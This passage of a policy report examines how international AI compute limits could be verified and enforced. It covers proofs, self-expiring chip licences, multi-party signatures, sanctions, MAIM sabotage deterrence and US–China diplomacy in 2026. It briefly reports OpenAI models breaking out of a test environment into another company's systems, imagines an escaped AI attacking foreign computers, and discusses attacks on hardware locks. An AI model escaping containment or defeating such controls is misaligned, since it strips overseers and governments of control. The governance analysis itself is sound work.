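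One critic answered that the rules for building bridges work because the builders want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit the gaps. Omohundro agrees that ordinary engineering is too weak against such an opponent, and sees this as a reason to demand more proofs. Under a treaty, the opponent might be a government with the chip in its own laboratory. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as a problem for future research. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the installed chip matches the design covered by the proof. So proofs would reduce the need for inspections less than they might seem to.

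### Whether neural networks can have such proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They propose using neural networks to discover useful methods, then having AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs, which they expect to work just as well. But they admit that the rewriting may require human-level AI, and some researchers think that waiting until then would be too late.

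For now, hardware that required proof of safe behaviour would block every frontier model. Even for a far smaller network, the proof by Zhong and colleagues covered only small changes to a given input. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that building verified tools instead of general-purpose AI would be uncompetitive. A treaty that bound everyone could remove that disadvantage, but the hardware would then amount to a ban on frontier AI, and governments could enforce such a ban without proofs.

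Omohundro suggests requiring a proof for each thing the network produces instead of for the network itself. That could work well when an AI writes software or designs a circuit, because the result can have a precise specification. It would not work when an AI advises a minister or helps a chemist plan an experiment.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the most practical objection was the work that proofs required. People had proved whole systems correct, including the seL4 kernel (the core of an operating system), but only with enormous effort. The critics expected AI to help find proofs, but they thought major help against the worst AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all.

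Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude has proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with the formal verification company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes but can't try every possible input. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash.

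EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. The proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read in full, but a proof-checking program can verify them. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

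AI is also starting to write proofs for hardware designs and operating systems. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of the proofs for a multicore processor. In one task, the researchers checked about 500 lines of AI-written definitions by hand, and the agents needed approval to change the design or specification. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich use AI agents to verify a small operating system kernel against a hardware model that includes interrupts and power failures.

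These results greatly weaken the objection that proofs take too much expert work, but the other objections still stand. "Does no harm" is harder to specify than "does not crash", which means nearly the same thing for every program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing models. The Anthropic proofs also cover only ordinary software, on a model of one kind of processor running Linux. A proof that a library can read any file without crashing is not evidence of what a neural network would do with the file's contents.

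The best use of this technology in an AI treaty may be to verify the guarantee processor's software. The software would be fairly small, and its tasks, counting operations and checking signatures, are easy to specify. It also matters because a single flaw in it could disable the controls on every chip. Each government could check the proof for itself. But the proof assumes that the chip carries out every instruction correctly, so it would not rule out the voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne describe.

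## Shared keys, shutdown and sanctions

The powers disagreed in 1946 about who could punish a country that broke the rules, and whether that country could block the punishment. Shared authorisation is meant to avoid this dispute. AI chips would run only while several independent parties kept giving cryptographic approval, so a party could punish a violator by withholding its own next approval, without winning a vote. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares this to permissive action links, the locks that stop any one person from using a nuclear weapon.

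A chip's permission to run has to expire by itself, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet (Petrie, 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*).

### Licences that run out

An earlier design by the same author, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), is called offline licensing. A regulator signs a small file that allows one chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time its operations. In Petrie's example the number is 10¹⁵, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The chip goes through four steps:

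1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
2. If it finds no valid licence, it requests one and does no other work.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
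4. It subtracts cycles as it works. When none are left, it stops and looks for another licence.

The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email and copy them to the chip. Licensing does not depend on what the chip is computing, so the regulator can only switch the chip on or off. Petrie thought a firmware update could add the system to chips already sold, since the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features.

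An owner who saved up a year's supply of licences could keep running their chips for a year after the regulator stopped signing new ones. Petrie therefore suggests that chips should prove they have used their old licences before they get more. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to be harder to break. It spreads thousands of small circuits through the chip, each controlling an essential operation such as routing data. Each circuit generates a random number and works only after it receives a signature on that number, so old licences can't be reused. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control. Petrie was mainly concerned with a secret private project that had a billion dollars to spend. Stopping a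 state that openly attacked its own chips was a more ambitious goal.

### Buterin's weekly signature

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a pause mechanism in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He would rather start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time, to give people time to prepare.

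Under Buterin's proposal, each piece of industrial AI hardware would contain a secure chip that let it run only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every machine, so the signers could not authorize one without authorizing all the others. Buterin also suggests requiring proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would make it hard to issue them secretly. Because the signatures are shared, they would have to specify the week they cover, and each machine would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

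Buterin thinks that a military project is the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and that governments would exempt their armed forces from any ordinary law. It would be much harder to exempt them from a signature that the hardware needs to run.

An all-or-nothing signature cannot be used to punish one party alone. If Buterin's signers discovered a forbidden training run in one country, they could stop it only by stopping everyone. By contrast, each of Petrie's licences applies to a single chip, so a regulator could cut off one smuggled shipment or one country.

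A pause would also help whoever had machines outside the system. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so even a 99 per cent cut would leave 200,000. If those were as fast as H100s and belonged to one government, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks while its rivals' machines stood idle. Buterin admits the plan has holes and calls it a stopgap, because he expects that within five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

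### Two signatures or three

Buterin chose to require all three signatures, but the system could also accept any two. In general, if a machine needs k signatures out of n, k signers can keep it running and n − k + 1 can stop it.

| | Any two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can keep the machines running** | Any two signers | Only all three together |
| **Who can stop them** | Any two signers | Any one signer |
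| **One signer is absent or loses its key** | The other two can carry on | Everything stops |
| **Someone forces one signer to refuse** | The other two can carry on | Everything stops |
| **Someone steals one key, or forces one signer to sign** | The culprit needs one more signature | The culprit needs two more |

Suppose each of three signers has a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any week, independently of the others, because of a technical fault or a political crisis. If the machines need all three signatures, they have a 79 per cent chance of stopping at least once in a year. If they need only two, the chance is about 1.5 per cent. But requiring fewer signatures increases the risk from theft. If a hacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each key, the chance of stealing enough to run the machines alone is 0.1 per cent when they need three signatures and 2.8 per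 cent when they need two.

Both rules keep the veto. In 1946 a veto would have protected a violator, because nothing would have happened to it unless the Security Council acted. When permission has to be renewed, a veto shuts the machines down, because they stop unless the signers act. If all three must sign, either of the others can shut down a violator's machines by refusing, but the violator can also shut down everyone else's, even if they have done nothing wrong.

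If two of three signatures are enough, no single signer can stop the machines or keep them running. But if the licences also name particular chips, two signers could shut down the third's machines and keep their own running, forming the kind of hostile majority that the Soviet Union feared. A rule that accepted any one signature would let each state license its own chips forever, restoring the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. Governments would therefore repeat the argument over the veto when choosing the rule, and each could refuse to join until it got the rule it wanted.

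*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the FlexHEG study, predicts that major states will insist on a veto over new rules. It proposes different thresholds for different decisions. All the main governments would have to sign a new set of rules, but a majority, or even a single government, could extend the current set when it was about to expire. If extensions also needed every government's signature, one government could demand concessions by threatening to let everybody's chips lock, and a government that had secretly unlocked its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

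Making extensions easy creates another loophole. A government could agree to stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre. The FlexHEG study suggests keeping each government's key inside a tamper-resistant processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the government could not approve two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details. If extensions need a majority and there are only three signers, two of them can still make demands of the third.

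### The power to switch off a country's computers

The FlexHEG study describes some value in letting rivals switch off each other's chips. If each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing, a country falling behind could threaten to do so to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. But it could use the same threat in a dispute about tariffs or territory.

The study therefore suggests that an operating licence could need a signature from only one of several major states. No one's chips would stop unless all of those states agreed, which would protect a small country with one powerful ally from abuse. The drawback is that a major state could break the rules and go on licensing itself, so the system could not punish the countries that matter most.

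Other safeguards limit what the signers can stop by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a licence only for computations above a certain size. The signers could also permanently approve some uses, such as running models they had already judged safe, or apply the veto only to chips for AI research. Buterin would leave out consumer devices and thinks the nuisance of getting a signature every week would discourage governments from adding them later.

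Belfield describes a narrower kind of shared authorisation, in which the chips for a frontier training run would start only after all the parties had approved that run. Ordinary work could continue during a dispute. However, the parties would need enough details about the run to judge it, and some of those details would be commercial secrets.

A hacker or an accident could also disable the chips permanently by destroying every copy of the signing keys. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences should also last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection or deliver new licences by hand.

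Longer licences protect honest owners from interruptions, but they also give violators more time to keep computing. With a week left on their licences, ten thousand H100s could do another 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only 2.4% of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap, but more than twice MIRI's limit.

### Sanctions and trade throttling

Withholding signatures has no effect on chips without a lock, and nearly all chips today lack one. Governments would need other penalties, which they could apply in stages. They might first stop selling chips to the violator, then restrict other trade, and finally abandon the limits.

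The FlexHEG study uses a simple model to estimate when the last of these threats would be enough. Let staying in the agreement be worth 1 to each of two rivals, and winning an AI race be worth V. Let p be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and w the chance that the first to cheat wins if it does not. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating then does not pay if

V(1 − p)w < 1.

With V = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a state should keep to the agreement unless cheating first would give it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Its chance of winning might be close to 50 per cent if its rival would notice at once and respond. The threshold depends heavily on V, which nobody can measure. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement (V = 2), the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

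Sanctions could help when detection is slow. If a cheat had a 90 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.215 with the same V and p, so sanctions would have to do the cheat harm equal to more than a fifth of what the agreement was worth to it. The harm would also have to start soon, because a government that expects to dominate the world in two years will not worry much about a recession in the third. Stopping chip sales takes especially long to have an effect, since the chips a country already has remain useful for several years.

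Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use trade pressure earlier, to get an agreement. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "trade throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If the threat worked, Washington could keep it in reserve as a penalty for cheating.

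China can also apply pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) listed restrictions on critical minerals among the American priorities in that year's trade talks, so each country has something the other needs. The American threat must also be believable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely. If Washington relaxes chip controls in return for other concessions, Beijing may reasonably expect it to do so again, even after a violation.

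### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a penalty that requires no signatures or treaty. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. No violator could veto the penalty, because each rival would act on its own judgement.

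The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act first rather than to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They say states would have a motive to attack rival AI projects anyway, and that clear warnings and agreed stages of escalation would make such attacks less dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says mutual threats of sabotage may be the default. The threats could keep the peace only if each side could see what the other was building and could damage it.

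David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's proposed agreement, doubts that a government could tell when to attack. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Inspections would make it easier to tell how close a country is to the line. But MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow inspections, and without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

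Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while people outside an AI company might not notice when its research no longer depended on its human researchers.

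Sabotage may also achieve too little. If an attack corrupts a model during training, the developer loses only the work done since the last good checkpoint. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage, because frontier data centres are large and hard to hide, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

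Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If those losses are about the same, the state might as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it would push the state towards less provocative methods and force it to spend money on protection. Those effects fall short of preventing superintelligence. To make continuing clearly worse than stopping, the rival would have to threaten something beyond the project, which would raise the risk of war.

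*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals might see as an escalation. But a company that is easy to sabotage is probably also easy to steal from, and few governments would leave their most valuable models exposed to theft for the sake of stability.

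Abecassis would move the red line to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. The threat of sabotage would then back up limits on computing, and governments would have much better evidence before they acted. However, they would be threatening to attack before anyone had built a dangerous system, and the limits would delay some of AI's benefits.

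### Whether a response would come in time

A penalty can stop a violation only if the violation is detected and the penalty takes effect before the violator finishes. Baruch thought a country that seized an atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb. For AI, the time a violator needs varies enormously. The table assumes inspectors discover each violation a month after it begins.

| Violation | Time the violator needs | Time left after detection |
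|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 9½ months | 8½ months |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 1 month | None |
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s | 1 month | None |
| Automated AI research that reaches superintelligence in a year | 12 months | 11 months |
| Automated AI research that reaches superintelligence in two weeks | 2 weeks | None |

In the first case, a weekly licence would expire with months to spare. Rules that expire every three months would probably also be quick enough, but a chip embargo might not be. In the second and third cases, the violator would finish the run and have the model before anyone could respond.

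The last two rows reflect a real disagreement. Abecassis thinks automated research might move too fast for rivals to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. In their critique of MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could quickly turn a lead of months into one that the other side could never close. If they are right, a few months may be too little time for sanctions, and governments will be tempted to attack on weak evidence.

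Locks on the chips can slow the response to a violation. If an agreement relies only on monitoring, a government that catches its rival cheating can drop its own limits the same day. If the chips enforce the limits, the violator may have spent years secretly learning to unlock its own chips, while the honest side has to start from nothing. The FlexHEG study therefore argues that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable, unless a violator could win or do catastrophic damage within hours. The honest governments could try to lift the limits by signing new rules, but if every government must sign, the violator could block them by refusing.

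## Whether rival states would accept such a regime

The United States and China would each need a reason to let the other check its chips and data centres. A government that mainly fears the other will cheat has such a reason, because mutual checks make it safer to limit its own AI development. A government has much less reason to agree if it expects to win the AI race or sees no danger in it.

### What checking a rival can change

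In a prisoner's dilemma, a state scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. Suppose instead that both governments think a race could end badly even for the winner, perhaps because nobody could control the AI it produced. They might score the outcomes like this, with A's score first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each now prefers to restrain if the other does. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will keep its promise. Restraint is worth 3q to A on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so A should restrain only if q is above 1/2. Two governments that want the same outcome may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will keep its promise.

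Verification can raise q and also reduce A's loss if B cheats. If A would discover the cheating early enough to rejoin the race and score 0.8 instead of 0, restraint has an expected score of 3q + 0.8(1 − q), which is higher than that of racing whenever q is above 1/6. Restraint could then be A's better choice even if A thought B would probably cheat. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact needs only this kind of confidence, backed by agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes.

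In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance, the US vice president, whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, which is the fear that verification is meant to reduce.

A state that races because it wants to win is harder to restrain. If A values racing alone at 5, it does better by racing even when it is certain that B will hold back. Verification then helps only if B would notice and respond before A had won. If A also expects to win an open race, and values that at 4, it would race even if it could see every chip in B's territory. A government that doubts the danger is in much the same position, because it thinks it has little to lose by racing.

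Much of what American leaders said in 2026 was of this second kind. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI business said they would support a coordinated slowdown. President Trump answered that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). He also called the concerns a hoax (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026). Vance called the companies' push for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026), but he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026).

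Xi Jinping has been more measured, saying at the September summit that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). His statement is weak evidence of what he would sign, since Stalin publicly endorsed strict atomic control in 1946 while continuing to build a bomb.

These attitudes could change faster than the technology for checking chips improves. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and notes that many people want a slowdown for ordinary reasons such as jobs. Its scenario for a deal begins after a "warning shot", an event alarming enough to make both governments reconsider. Without such an event, better verification would probably persuade only officials who already worry about AI.

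### The leader's objection and the follower's

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. He has a good case, because a cap affects the leader first, while the follower can keep improving until it reaches the cap. China could spend the pause building its own chip industry, and if the deal then collapsed, the United States could not get its lead back. A lead also helps safety, because a country that is a year ahead can spend some of that year testing its models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, says the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

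Supporters of a deal answer that the lead may be only a few months and will not last. The American atomic monopoly ended far sooner than General Groves had expected. They argue that a government that expects its lead to shrink should trade it while it still has value, and that being first to build superintelligence is no benefit if nobody knows how to control it. Scher and colleagues rely on that last argument when they concede that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement. The argument will persuade only people who accept its premise, and someone who thinks the danger is small can reasonably prefer to keep even a short lead.

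China's objection is the reverse. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. On this view, Amodei's call for a slowdown is another way to protect the American lead. The suspicion is understandable, because American officials have proposed talks on AI safety while refusing to discuss chip exports, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in November. If both countries agreed to stop where they are, a temporary American lead would become permanent.

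How much of this is true depends on the kind of limit. If the United States had five times as many AI chips as China and both agreed to stop adding any, the ratio would stay at five to one. But if both agreed to the same maximum size of training run, China could train models as large as the Americans could. Plan A's supporters want something like the second arrangement, a shared ceiling that rises at the same rate for both. The United States could also offer China chips, or a share in the benefits of AI, in return for restraint.

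Each of these offers strengthens the American objection. An equal ceiling lets China catch up, while one proportional to present capacity keeps it behind. Washington and Moscow had a similar quarrel in 1946 over the order of steps. Verification doesn't settle which ceiling to choose, because inspectors can check either. The governments would have to agree on how large a lead, if any, the deal should preserve.

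### Secrets and money

The risk of espionage through inspection worries the leading country most. American officials would have to admit inspectors from China, which they already accuse of stealing AI technology. Methods that send out only hashes or proofs would leak less, but most of the methods that work today require inspectors on site.

A first agreement could avoid the worst of this by starting with information that is not very secret. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of IFP proposals in Noahpinion, calls the commercial and geopolitical worries about sharing some technical data "manageable". The data are industry-wide figures, such as how a model's abilities tend to improve with more computation and data, and most frontier companies in both countries probably know them already. The argument is sound for these figures, but a treaty that capped training would require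 information about what a particular company was doing with its chips, which is much closer to what companies want to hide.

The commercial cost is easier to estimate. If a cap left 100,000 H100s idle, the owner would lose about $1.75 billion a year in rent, at $2 an hour per chip. But most proposals allow chips to be used for serving customers, so the owner would use many of them that way. Investors would lose more, because they have paid for data centres expecting future models to be far more capable.

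Company leaders nevertheless say they would support a slowdown if it applied to everyone. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if they all slow down together, each can go on selling what it has. A limit known in advance might also cost American companies less than the sudden restrictions they already face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that the government made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. But the companies risk little by voicing support while no government is offering such a limit, and nobody can tell how many would accept one that cut into next year's revenue.

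### Too much power

Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose international control because of the power it would create. An authority that could stop any large computation anywhere would have great influence over economies that depended on AI. People could not escape a worldwide regime by moving to another country. If one faction captured the authority, no outside power would be left to resist it, and the authority might be the only body with access to the most capable systems.

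Most current proposals try to avoid building such a body. Under MIRI's agreement the United States and China could each block the other, and Plan A has no global regulator. These designs protect the two leading powers from a world authority, but they do less for other countries. A country such as Brazil or Indonesia would have to open its data centres under rules that it could not vote on. Guarantees such as a permanent right to run models already judged safe would help smaller countries. An expiry date, after which the regime would need fresh consent, would also help, but it would give a patient violator a date to plan for.

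Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race could concentrate power even more, by leaving a few people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if the race would produce one winner, but if several companies and countries would stay roughly level, the regime would seem to concentrate power more than the race.

The objection about surveillance is that an authoritarian government could use powers such as tracking researchers against its critics at home and say that a treaty required it. The safeguards would also work unevenly. An American engineer who reported a secret data centre might have the support of the press and the courts, while a Chinese engineer who did the same could be charged with spying. Inspectors would then learn more from whistleblowers in the United States, and Americans could fairly complain that the deal bound them more tightly.

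The reply to the surveillance objection is that inspectors would mostly check machines, and that authoritarian governments already watch their citizens without a treaty. More capable AI would give them better tools for this, so failing to limit AI would also reduce freedom. This reply is fairly convincing if the limit is high, because the largest data centres are few and inspecting them would hardly affect ordinary people. But the objection gets stronger as better algorithms force the limit down, because if it fell to 16 chips, governments would have to inspect small businesses and university departments.

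### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. IFP later counted more than 1,300 signatures. Besides Amodei, the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. They asked Washington to help develop the tools needed to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one.

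The United States and China held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. China did not answer immediately. Its trade negotiator called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese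 account did not mention the proposal.

At the summit on 25 and 26 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text used "AI" throughout (both are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). A spokesman in Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

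Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has explained which incidents would count or what a notice would contain. The channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that some experts consider cybersecurity and crisis management the most promising areas for cooperation. But each country decides for itself what to report, so a government secretly breaking a limit would not disclose it through the channel. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

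In November the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but the plan did not include a commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would be one of the hardest promises to check, because an outsider watching a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer considered the decision or just pressed a button when the software recommended it. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

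Two other initiatives fall outside the talks between Washington and Beijing. On 29 September American AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree to keep humans in control of AI. Britain will pursue the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

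| | What it contains | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| ***Pacing the Frontier*, July** | A request for tools to slow AI development | Asks governments to help develop it |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel, September** | Talks on risks, notices of serious incidents | None |
| **White House accord, September** | Voluntary safety commitments by American companies | Outside auditors, but no role for a foreign government |
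| **Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November** | Human involvement in military decisions | None announced |
| **Manchester Compact, proposed in November** | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks are an aim, still to be negotiated |

None of the agreements limits how much AI either country may build, so inspectors do not yet have a limit to check. The auditors under the White House accord come closest to verification. If they learned to measure what companies do with their chips, a later treaty could use the same methods, though China would want its own auditors.

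### What Chinese researchers want from verification

Chinese scholars have their own reasons to want checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong discusses Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected institutions access to its Mythos model at first. Anthropic presented this as responsible, and Dong thinks the company was also claiming the moral high ground. From Beijing, an American company that decides for itself what is safe and who may use its model looks like a rival asking for trust, and American officials say much the same about Chinese companies.

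In November, Chinese and Western researchers took up the problem together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They look for lessons in past cooperation and ask how governments could turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, someone could check the claim that a data centre trained no model above 10²⁵ FLOP, but not the broad goal of keeping AI under human control. They divide the methods into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, inspectors and auditors belong to the first, re-runs and cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitoring equipment in and around data centres to the third.

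Shih and colleagues regard the three as complementary, which makes sense given how each can fail. A proof can show that a declared training run followed the rules, but only inspectors or monitoring equipment can show that the chips did nothing else. Shih and colleagues also want research on verification that both countries trust. Trust matters because China's regulator, which suspected a backdoor in Nvidia's H20, would also suspect one in a monitoring device that Americans had designed alone. If Chinese engineers helped design the device and test it by attacking it, their government would have its own people who could vouch for it.

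The paper makes only modest claims about how soon any of this could be ready. It says that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing, with help from public authorities and industry. Researchers wrote it, and neither government has adopted it. Its best evidence of Chinese interest may be that Chinese scholars were willing to put their names to it.

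China already accepts some foreign inspection. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites there alongside two Chinese bodies, both within ministries led by the Communist Party. Chinese regulators seldom have the independence to enforce a treaty against their own government, but the post argues that competence and openness can partly make up for this. The precedent is encouraging about inspection procedures but less so about protecting secrets, because a foreign inspector learns little at a civilian power station that would help a rival, but might learn a great deal at a leading AI company.

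China would also have to decide who speaks for it. Asia Society counts eight government bodies with a stake in AI, including the internet regulator, the security ministries and the army, as well as newer technical networks. None of them has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. An American team that wanted to agree on how to measure a training run might not know which of them to contact. Asia Society therefore expects one to two years of work through several channels at once, with technical experts in some and diplomats in others. It does not expect this work to end in a single arms control treaty.

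### Tools first or agreement first

Supporters of a deal disagree about where to begin. One group wants to build verification now, so that governments can use it if they later decide to slow down. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical skills together. *Pacing the Frontier* makes a similar but more general request.

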